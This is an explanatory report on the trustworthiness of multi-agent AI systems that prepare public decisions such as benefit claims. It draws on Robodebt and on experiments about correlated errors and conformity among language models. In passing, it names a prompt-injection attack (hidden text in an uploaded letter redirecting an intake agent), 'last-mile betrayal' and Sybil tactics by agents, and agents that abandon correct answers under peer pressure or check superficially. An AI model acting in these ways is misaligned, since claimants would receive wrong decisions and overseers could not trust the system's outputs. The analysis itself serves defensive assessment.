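# Trustworthiness and assurance of multi-agent AI systems in high-stakes public decisions

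## AI agents in public decisions: the basics

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that plans steps towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the results and continues. Two or more agents that can affect one another's information or actions form a multi-agent system. Public bodies already use agents for office work, and some governments plan networks in which the agents of different institutions pass cases to one another. Such networks may eventually prepare decisions about benefits, medical treatment, policing or the use of force. People who depend on those decisions need a reason to rely on the system, which is hard to provide when a health service, a contractor and a citizen each use their own agent and nobody controls the whole system.

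### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, describes an agent as a language model wrapped in two layers of ordinary software. The report calls these layers the harness and the scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model as new input. It can also contain a checkpoint where the loop stops until a person approves the next action. The scaffold connects the model to tools such as a database search or a memory.

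Take an agent with the task of collecting medical evidence for a benefit claim. The claimant reports a spinal injury, so the agent plans to look for hospital letters. It acts by searching the hospital's records. It observes that one letter mentions a pain clinic in another city. Then it goes round again, this time searching the clinic's records, a step that nobody had specified in advance. ("Plan" is shorthand. Reid and colleagues mean only that the model produces output that people would call planning if a person had produced it.)

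A fixed workflow can use the same language model without being an agent. A programmer might write instructions to fetch the last twelve months of the family doctor's notes, have the model summarise them, and send the summary on. The model chooses the words of the summary but never the next step, so the workflow would miss the pain clinic. However, an official can read the whole procedure before it goes live and list everything it could do, which nobody can do for an agent with a broad task. According to Reid and colleagues, many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. One safeguard they suggest is to ask whether a workflow would do the job.

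*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises work by an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It uses "AI agent" for a single system of the kind just described, and generally uses "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue it over a longer period. Vendors and ministries do not keep to this usage, which matters when they publish counts of their "agents".

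### Links, handoffs and principals

A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. It may be a structured request between programs, a message in plain English, or a shared file that one agent writes and another reads. Links can arise without anyone intending them. Reid and colleagues give the example of office agents that work for different employees but use the same documents, calendars or code. Two running copies of one design count as two agents, because each holds its own information about the task.

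A handoff is the point at which one agent passes information or a task to another. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The principal usually stays the same in a handoff within one office, but when a citizen's agent hands a case to a ministry's agent, the case moves between principals who may want different outcomes and cannot inspect each other's systems.

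### What makes a public decision different

A high-stakes public decision is a decision by or for a public body that can seriously affect a person's rights, income, liberty, health or life. Refusing a disability benefit is high-stakes, while choosing a library's opening hours is not. Governments "provide access to benefits, licences, emergency services and justice", as a working group of officials put it in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, and few other organisations affect daily life as much.

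Firms also make grave decisions, such as refusing a mortgage or rejecting an insurance claim, but only the state has the legal power to fine people, detain them, or take a child into care. The state also owes its services to everyone who qualifies, including people whose cases are rare, messy and expensive to handle, whereas a firm can largely choose its market. Someone refused by the benefits agency cannot take the claim to a competing agency. Public decisions usually come with a right of appeal, which a firm's customers may lack, but an appeal can take months, and the claimant still needs money to live on during that time.

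These differences affect how much error is tolerable. Reid and colleagues leave each deploying organisation to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of controls. This rule is workable for a firm, because bad service loses customers and the firm bears at least part of the damage. An agency that wrongly refuses a claim may save money, at least until the appeal. It also cannot drop the group of people its AI agents serve badly, so its own costs are a poor guide to how reliable the system has to be.

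### Three governance arrangements

Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents, not by the number of agents or how capable the models are.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. A public-sector example is GenAI.mil, the AI platform of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes how staff build their own agents there with a Google tool, while the department sets the security rules for all of them. The example is not a perfect fit, because Reid and colleagues allow an "organisation" to be a division or even a team. Agents from two commands with conflicting aims could therefore raise the problems of federated governance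 within a single department.

Federated governance means that several organisations run agents together under agreed rules and none governs the whole. The rules are partly contractual, covering obligations, liability and disputes, and partly technical, such as common message formats and shared identity systems. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because both work within an international framework. The nearest public example is Bürokratt, Estonia's network of virtual assistants on the websites of public bodies. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) develops and manages Bürokratt, while each institution defines the sources its own assistant uses. RIA's role is strong for a federation, but federated governance can include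 a single mediating party that sets the terms.

In an open environment, agents meet with no common authority or agreed rules. A deployer may not know whose agent is on the other side, what that agent is trying to achieve, or whether it is an AI at all. Reid and colleagues conclude that the most reliable approach is to treat every counterparty as potentially hostile. The public example, from Estonia, is still in preparation. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* project is developing the rules and technical foundations that public services would need to deal safely with agents acting for people and businesses. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* reports that the prime minister has backed digital identities for such agents. If Estonia succeeds and the rules bind everyone who connects, the setting will become federated.

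An organisation can also misjudge which arrangement it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that when someone sends an AI browser or a personal agent to a service designed for human visitors, the system then contains an agent that the organisation does not govern, even though the organisation has changed nothing.

### A benefit claim with five agents

In a hypothetical case, a woman with a spinal injury claims a disability benefit, and five AI agents handle her claim in turn.

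| Agent | Run by | Acts for | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's assistant | A commercial provider she chose | The claimant | Completes the claim and answers follow-up questions |
| Intake agent | The benefits agency | The agency | Checks the claim, asks for what is missing, opens the case |
| Medical-evidence agent | The health service | The health service | Finds relevant records and summarises them |
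| Fraud-scoring agent | A contractor | The agency, under contract | Compares the case with other data and assigns a risk score |
| Decision-drafting agent | The benefits agency | The agency | Drafts an award or a refusal, with reasons |

An agency officer then reads the draft and signs it. The agency handles 400,000 claims a year, or about 1,600 per working day. If the chain produced wrong drafts for 1% of claims and the officers caught none of them, 4,000 people a year would receive a wrong decision.

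The agency alone governs the intake and drafting agents, so the relation between those two is singular. Its relations with the health service and the contractor are federated, based on a data-sharing agreement and a contract. The contractor counts as a separate party because it governs the fraud-scoring agent itself, deciding how it works and when to update it, while the agency sees only the scores. If the contractor merely provided or hosted the technology behind the agency's own agent, Reid and colleagues would treat the two as jointly deploying one agent.

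That leaves the claimant's assistant, which the agency did not choose and cannot inspect. The agency could require claimants to log in and accept terms of use on behalf of their software. Reid and colleagues would count this arrangement as federated, provided the agency can rely on users to keep to the terms. But an agency with a duty to consider every valid claim has much less freedom than a shop to turn away people who refuse the terms or break them, particularly if a claimant uses an assistant because her condition makes the form hard to complete. The link between her assistant and the intake agent is therefore best treated as open. False or garbled information that enters through this link can pass down the rest of the chain, even though the agents there are all under contract or direct control.

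### How far deployment has gone

The broadest figures come from the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), which found that 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed use AI in at least one area of government. By 2025, 31 countries used AI in internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 used it to support policymaking and 12 in oversight and accountability. In 64% of the countries, governments used generative AI, which includes language models, mostly for lower-risk work such as drafting, searching and summarising.

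The survey covers all kinds of AI and has no separate figure for agents. Germany and the United States did not take part. The findings on safeguards are less encouraging than those on adoption, with 14 of the 36 countries requiring a risk assessment before deployment and 11 carrying out audits afterwards.

Bürokratt comes closer to a network of agents, at least in theory. Estonia's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, told Thian in *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* that 18 organisations were participating, a count Apolitical dates to October 2025. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025) gives a newer figure of 22 public-sector "service environments" as of March 2026, though these may not be quite the same unit as organisations. Estonia's national contact point supplied this policy-database entry, and an OECD analyst updated it in November 2026.

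The assistants do modest work in those places. RIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page last updated in June 2026, describes a virtual assistant that helps people find information about public services and directs them to a human representative when it cannot help. Apolitical's case study sets out a roadmap with a more ambitious planned design, in which each institution runs its own agent within a cooperating network and the agents file applications or make bookings for people. The case study found few published measures of results. Bürokratt is evidence that many public bodies can share one system for routing questions, but it does not yet provide evidence about agents that prepare decisions together.

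GenAI.mil has the largest reported numbers of users and agents. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the department opened the platform in December 2025 and later added Agent Designer, which lets staff without coding skills build agents for multi-step tasks and share them with their teams. By mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after the tool became available, staff had built over 103,000 agents, an official told Breaking Defense. In a statement of 26 June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) reported over 1.6 million users and "hundreds of thousands of AI agents". Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* puts the number of agents at more than half a million, but Google, which supplies the tool, sponsored it, so the CDAO's less precise figure is safer to use.

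The number of agents built is a poor measure of how much people rely on them. In April the official put usage at about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is fewer than two sessions per agent per week, and since popular agents may account for thousands of sessions each, many others must have sat idle. The official said the agents typically draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. A human user is supposed to review each draft before it is submitted. As of June, the quality of the work was still an open question (Fortune, 2026).

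These figures also don't show that the agents work with one another. Hundreds of thousands of agents that individuals build for their own work are very different from five agents that jointly produce a decision. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the department was now looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping the workflows they take part in. By then, 1.7 million of roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform.

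Industry was in a similar position in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that companies had many agents but that deliberate coordination between them was rare. The main exception was programming, where a lead agent hands parts of a task to several workers at once. Some customer-service systems passed a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but typically in a single handoff that carried the full original context, often with only one agent active at a time. The consultations covered only a selection of firms, so they cannot show how common coordination was across industry, and they did not focus on government. Still, nothing in the Estonian or American figures suggests that public bodies were ahead.

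The five-agent claim therefore describes where practice is heading more than current practice, and the agents may not be introduced in the order the table lists them. An agency would have to buy, test and approve its own agents and then negotiate with the health service and the contractor, whereas a claimant needs no one's permission to use an agent. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers can approve their own use of a broad, highly autonomous agent without going through any risk or compliance department, and that such agents are starting to use services that firms built for human customers. A benefits agency could become part of a multi-agent system before it has deployed a second agent of its own.

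## Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude of relying on someone or something to behave as expected, and trustworthiness is whatever justifies that reliance. People often trust an agency that does not deserve it, or distrust one that would have decided their claim correctly. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, which goes only to the trustworthy, rather than more trust. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) draws on her work to argue that an organisation can control whether it acts in a trustworthy way and what evidence it gives of this, but each person decides whether to trust it.

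Researchers use "trust" and "trustworthiness" inconsistently. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that "trustworthiness" sometimes means a real attribute of the trusted party and sometimes an observer's perception of it. Defining trustworthiness as a perception makes misplaced trust hard to discuss, because an agency that fooled everyone would count as trustworthy.

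Usage figures are also a poor guide to trust because, as the public-sector reformer Pia Andrews points out, people have no choice about dealing with government. A claimant who completes the agency's form may simply need the money.

### Who relies on whom

In the five-agent benefit claim, "trust" could describe three relations. The claimant trusts the agency to treat her fairly and apply the law. The officer trusts the software enough to sign a draft without redoing the work behind it. The drafting agent relies on the medical summary only in the weaker sense that it uses the summary without checking it against the hospital records.

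Evidence about one of these relations is weak evidence about the others. A poll might show high public confidence in the agency while its officers approve bad drafts with little scrutiny. Officers might be right to rely on the drafting agent for common conditions but not for a rare spinal injury. An agency could even raise public confidence by advertising that a human signs every decision, although the officer's reliance on the draft may be the weakest part of the process.

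### What a public decision system has to get right

There is no agreed list of what trustworthiness requires. Smith and colleagues use ability, benevolence and integrity, which come from research on trust in people and organisations. Andrews wants government systems to be lawful, accurate, consistently applied and appealable. Lists for AI systems, such as those Mehrotra and colleagues collect, tend to emphasise technical properties like robustness and safety. For a system that prepares public decisions, these lists can be reduced to six requirements.

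| Requirement | What it means | How the benefit claim could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The system gets the right result on the cases it actually receives | The medical summary leaves out the pain clinic |
| Reliability | It does so consistently | The same file leads to an award on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday |
| Security | Outsiders cannot tamper with it or extract private data | Hidden text in an uploaded letter redirects the intake agent |
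| Lawfulness | Each step has a legal basis and applies the correct legal test | The draft relies on a condition that the statute does not contain |
| Impartiality | Like cases receive like treatment | The fraud score rises because of the claimant's postcode |
| Openness to correction | People can understand and challenge a decision, and the agency fixes its errors | The refusal gives no reasons that she could contest |

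Benevolence has no row of its own because it is a quality of the agency rather than the software. It shows mainly in how the agency treats people who are in difficulty or who complain.

Engineers can test much of a system's competence, reliability and security by running the software, but its lawfulness depends on statute, and its openness to correction depends on staff, deadlines and appeal bodies. A high score on one requirement does not make up for failing another. Perfect reliability can even make another failure worse, as happened in Australia.

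### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The Australian government began it in 2015 and persisted with it until November 2019. It used ordinary software that compared records and did simple arithmetic, not AI agents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined what went wrong.

The legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview, including its account of how the scheme worked. The Department of Human Services compared the income that employers reported to the tax office with the income that recipients declared to the department. This comparison produced 866,857 possible overpayments for the first three financial years it covered. The department then told recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If someone did not reply,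 could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period. It recorded an overpayment wherever the average was above the amount a recipient could earn before losing benefit.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and correctly declared no income for the 13 fortnights she then spent on benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to owe money for the fortnights when she earned nothing and most needed support.

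Australian law based entitlement on the income a person actually received in each fortnight. The Royal Commission found that averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. Before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the change would need legislation. The proposal for Cabinet then left out averaging and falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change.

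The software also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when employer names failed to match. But the scheme would have been unlawful even if every bug had been fixed, because its central rule was unlawful and the software applied it as designed. Automation multiplied the harm. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, whereas from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

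Recipients had little chance of correcting the result. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Its website had told them to keep payslips for six months, yet the reviews went back as far as five years. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal among the checks that proved ineffective. A formal right of appeal is therefore weak evidence that people can get a system's errors corrected. The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of automated decisions, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

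Some people were harmed because they trusted the department, and more public trust would have led to more such cases. They followed the letter's instructions to log on and confirmed an annual income figure that was correct. Nobody warned them that the software would then average that figure and raise a debt.

### Three grounds for trusting another party's agent

A modern version of Robodebt could involve agents from several organisations, and each organisation would need some basis for relying on the others' output. Reid and colleagues identify a different basis for each of the three governance arrangements.

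When one organisation runs every agent, it can rely on provenance, which means knowing where an agent came from. The benefits agency wrote the drafting agent's instructions and set its permissions, so it knows what it has deployed. The drafts can still be wrong, however. The Department of Human Services knew exactly where its averaging software came from, and the software still produced errors.

When organisations share rules, trust between them is based on an agreement or on a third party that vouches for them. The benefits agency can use the health service's summaries because a data-sharing agreement specifies, for example, which records the medical-evidence agent must search. The agency still depends on the health service to keep to the agreement and on someone to notice if it does not.

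The agency has neither basis for trusting the claimant's assistant. Reid and colleagues describe trust in an open environment as "verified or absent", so the agency has to check each interaction. It can easily ask the hospital whether it issued a particular letter, but checking how far the claimant can walk on a bad day is close to impossible because no database records it. The agency also has to check the content of each message, not only its sender, because a genuine claimant's assistant can still get a date wrong.

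Reid and colleagues warn that trust inferred from past behaviour, which is how people usually judge one another, is open to manipulation. They describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust in low-stakes dealings and exploits it when the stakes are high. For example, a dishonest claims service could submit hundreds of accurate small claims, then use its reputation to get a few large false ones accepted. If the agency caught it, the service could return under a new identity. It could also pose as many independent parties that confirm one another's claims, a tactic known as a Sybil attack.

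Track records can mislead even when everyone is honest. A person's past conduct is evidence of character partly because they remain the same person, but a provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the agent keeps its name and record. Records also provide less evidence than they appear to. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of cases, enough to affect thousands of claimants a year, has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent handoffs without one.

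### An experiment on trust between agents

Language models adjust to a partner's track record, at least in one simple game. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (June 2026), Yujiao Chen reported an experiment in which four agents had to escape from a room by submitting a four-part password. Each agent could solve one arithmetic puzzle, which supplied one part. For the other parts, it could see which agents had endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

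In each round, an agent could pass, submit a password, or pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. A correct password freed all surviving agents, who kept their unspent coins as their score. A wrong one eliminated the agent that submitted it. If nobody submitted a password, the game eliminated an agent at random.

Three agents ran the model under test, while the fourth followed a script that determined when its answers were right. Chen measured trust as the reduction in paid checks relative to a copy of the same model that kept no memory between games. This comparison separates trust from general caution, since some models check far more than others regardless of their partner. It also requires no claim about what happens inside the model.

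| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, partner always right | Checks, partner wrong in first game | Share of checks aimed at that partner (no memory → after failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
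| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when the partner was always right. After a failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the partner that had failed. Chen describes Opus and Sonnet as rechecking the whole team. The figures support this better for Opus than for Sonnet, which checked no more after one failure than it did with a faultless partner. The contrast between the two pairs of models also depends on the pattern of failures. When the partner failed in the first two games, Opus and Sonnet aimed more than half of their checks at it. When the two failures were four games apart, the share was 37% for Opus and 24% for Sonnet.

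Chen's samples were small, with 10 runs per model in each disrupted condition and 5 with the reliable partner, and Chen treats comparisons between models as descriptive. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and the scripted partner could not react to the others. Differences as large as GPT-5.1's shift towards the failed partner are probably real in this game, but they are a poor basis for choosing a model to handle benefit claims.

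Chen also argues that forcing agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest survival rate in the disrupted games, 44% against 84% for GPT-5.1. Almost all of its losses came from the penalty for failing to submit a password. The general point is sensible, since a claimant also suffers when an agency checks for months and decides nothing. But how much checking is too much depends on the stakes, and the game's stakes are artificial. In the game, an agent that submitted a wrong password was itself eliminated, whereas in the benefit chain the claimant is the one harmed when an agent skips a check.

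For a public agency, the drop in checking may be the more worrying result. A partner escaped most scrutiny after a few correct answers, and a last-mile betrayal depends on that lack of scrutiny. When Chen had the partner fail after three good games, Opus and Sonnet did check more, but only after the first bad answer had gone through.

### Can software be trustworthy at all?

Some scholars would object to most of this vocabulary. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) draw on relational ethics and African communitarian philosophy to argue that trust is a moral relationship, in which one person holds expectations about another's motives, character and responsibilities. On this view, people can rely on a bridge, but if it collapses, their grievance is against the engineers. The same would apply to an AI agent. Amugongo and colleagues also warn that calling artefacts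 trustworthy moves trust away from people and can hide who is responsible.

This is a convincing objection to calling software trustworthy by itself, but public decisions do not come from software alone. Amugongo and colleagues themselves discuss research in which people trust a combination of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms. Smith and colleagues likewise assess the AI system together with its use, the organisation behind it and the legal setting. An agency and its system can then be called trustworthy jointly, because the agency has duties and can answer for breaking them.

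Their case study shows why the joint assessment is needed, since testing the software alone could not have settled whether its use was lawful. Revenue NSW, which collects debts for the Australian state of New South Wales, had automated the seizure of money from debtors' bank accounts. Seizure orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. The state ombudsman concluded that the agency had the legal power to seize money but that full automation was unlawful because it removed the human discretion that the law required.

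In 2018 the agency introduced a machine-learning model that uses more than 20 attributes to identify debtors who are likely to be vulnerable. Their accounts are exempt from automatic seizure, and a case worker contacts each person and decides what to do. The state government later named the system an example of trustworthy AI. That judgment deserves some caution because it came from the government itself, and because much of the case study rests on interviews with people who built, ran or oversaw the system. Still, the agency changed its own conduct along with the software, and the improvement depended on both changes.

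This reply is harder to apply to the five-agent claim because the agents belong to four organisations. The benefits agency signs the decision, so its trustworthiness is the natural one to judge, but that depends partly on agents it does not control.

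## Why reliable agents can form an unreliable system

An agency that depends on other organisations' agents could ask each organisation to show that its own agent is safe, but this would not establish that the system as a whole is safe. In the disability claim, the health service would test the medical-evidence agent, the contractor would test the fraud-scoring agent, and the benefits agency would test its own two. Even if these tests went well, and the provider of the claimant's assistant also produced good results, the five agents could still be unreliable when working together.

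Reliable agents do not necessarily form a reliable system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". A whole shares some properties of its parts but not others. For example, a wall of lightweight red bricks is red but can be very heavy.

The inference from safe agents to a safe system relies on four assumptions that usually go unstated:

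- The agents' errors are independent of one another.
- Later agents catch earlier mistakes.
- Words keep their meaning as they pass from one agent to the next.
- The agents' interaction creates no failures that a test of each agent alone would miss.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each of the five agents gets 98% of claims right, their errors are independent, a single error makes the decision wrong, and nobody corrects it. The probability that all five get a claim right is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%. Of the agency's 400,000 claims a year, about 38,400 would end in a wrong decision, although every supplier could truthfully report an error rate of 2%. For the chain to get 99% of claims right, each agent would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

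In a real chain, some errors do not lead to wrong decisions. A misspelt street name rarely changes an award, and an officer will catch some of the bad drafts. There are also fewer wrong decisions when the agents' errors overlap. If all five agents went wrong on the same difficult claims, only 8,000 decisions a year would be wrong, compared with 40,000 if no two ever went wrong on the same claim. So 38,400 is close to the worst case for agents of this quality, as long as they do not make one another less accurate.

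A single agent doing all five steps would face the same multiplication. For this reason, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) divides the error rate of a multi-agent system by that of a single agent doing the same task. A ratio above 1 means coordination added errors, and a ratio below 1 means it removed some. The ratio depends largely on whether later agents correct mistakes or introduce new ones.

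### Whether later agents catch mistakes

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured repairs directly by comparing the answer at each stage with the correct one. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question on logic, programming or a standard exam subject, an executor worked on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most errors in the final answers began with the planner.

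Barrak reports that the rate of repairing wrong answers ranged from 1.3% to 10%, and the rate of spoiling correct ones from 0.25% to 1.9%, depending on the model and its role. The study's accuracy tables imply that the planner was wrong in about 17% of runs and the final answer in about 13%, so two further agents removed only about a quarter of the errors. All of the net benefit came from runs in which one of the two weaker models went first. When Gemini was the planner, about as many answers were wrong at the end as at the start. These results come from pipelines with a structured handoff, which in most comparisons did better than simply passing the answer along.

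Multiple-choice questions make the critic's task easier because the critic sees the whole question. In the benefit claim, the drafting agent sees only what earlier agents pass on. If the medical-evidence agent misses the pain clinic, the drafting agent receives a fluent summary with no visible gap. It could discover the omission only by searching the original records, which the data-sharing agreement may not allow. Reid and colleagues also point out in their 2026 report that agents do best in programming, where errors surface quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified person must check the answer.

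Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and found that they failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Experts read records of the runs and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Several systems included a checking agent, but its checks were often superficial. For example, one checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

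Those failure rates are out of date because they come from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models carrying out investigations, and found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with the two other models it compared. However, runs with a verification failure were much more likely to fail overall. In a forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later agents in the chain settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had supplied any substantive evidence.

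### Checkers that share their mistakes

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by using several of them. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this idea to language models, seeking reliability through redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents. Suppose the benefits agency has three agents check every draft and follows the majority. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always go wrong on the same drafts, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the two extra checkers add nothing, even though overlapping errors reduce the damage when agents work in a chain.

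Different language models make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

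Some overlap in errors beyond chance is expected, since people also tend to choose the most tempting wrong option. It is more worrying that accurate models shared more errors than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated the panel's number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

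effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

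Some of the answers counted as errors are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

A correlation of this size would about double the error rate of the agency's panel of three. If the checkers always gave the same verdict as each other on 39% of drafts and judged the rest independently, the majority would be wrong about 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% if they judged every draft independently. Over a year, that would mean about 22,400 wrong verdicts instead of 11,200.

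A group of models can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

When models share errors, a second chance is also less likely to correct a mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers picking models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so error does not explain the whole gap. Still, if one agency's model misjudges a claimant,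 the next agency's model could make the same mistake, and so could an appeal body that uses a similar model.

### Agents that defer to one another

Models can make the same errors without communicating. When they can see one another's answers, agreement becomes even weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because some will have changed a correct answer to match the group.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open-weight models (which anyone can download) to answer questions alone, and then again after reading that four other models agreed on a wrong answer.

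| Test | Correct answers switched to the peers' answer: one wrong peer | Correct answers switched to the peers' answer: four wrong peers in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Hard science, multiple choice | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| Factual recall, free answer | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Lucky guesses inflate the multiple-choice figures, since a model has little reason to defend a guess. But even when a model had already kept its answer against one wrong peer, the group of four changed 14.7% of those answers on general knowledge and 34.4% on science. The models gave in most often when they had no way to work out the answer. On the recall test, they gave up 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers and 74.4% of those that were dates, both of which are common in benefit claims, compared with 59.8% for people's names.

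Every instruction that made the models clearly better at resisting wrong peers also made them worse at accepting correct ones. On the general-knowledge test, the strongest earlier method preserved 7.9 percentage points more of the correct answers but lowered the acceptance rate for valid corrections by 15.3 points. Asking the model to reason before answering improved both abilities, but only on subjects where it could reliably derive the answer itself.

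An agent's response to its peers can also depend on which group they belong to. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers who all agreed on the same mistake. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. The difference appeared even when the groups were just called "blue" and "green". In a system that spans several organisations, agents might therefore give less weight to a correct warning from the health service's agent because it comes from another organisation.

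In an experiment on people, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found that an ally from the majority's own group made no difference to the models. Hussain and Nielbo, who did not label the peers by group, found that a lone dissenter reduced conformity by 7.5 points on general knowledge and 16 points on recall. The group labels may explain the different results, but most of the pressure to conform remained even in Hussain and Nielbo's study.

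Both experiments used open-weight models, which usually perform worse than the best commercial ones. However, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. Models conformed strongly when the group's answer was close to their own, but negligibly when it was far away. Errors may therefore spread most easily through a series of small, plausible changes.

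### The 93-person contact list

A case from the AI Village shows how something one agent made up can become a shared record. The AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do. Each agent has its own computer and memory files, and the agents talk in a group chat and work on a common goal. In spring 2025, four agents using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

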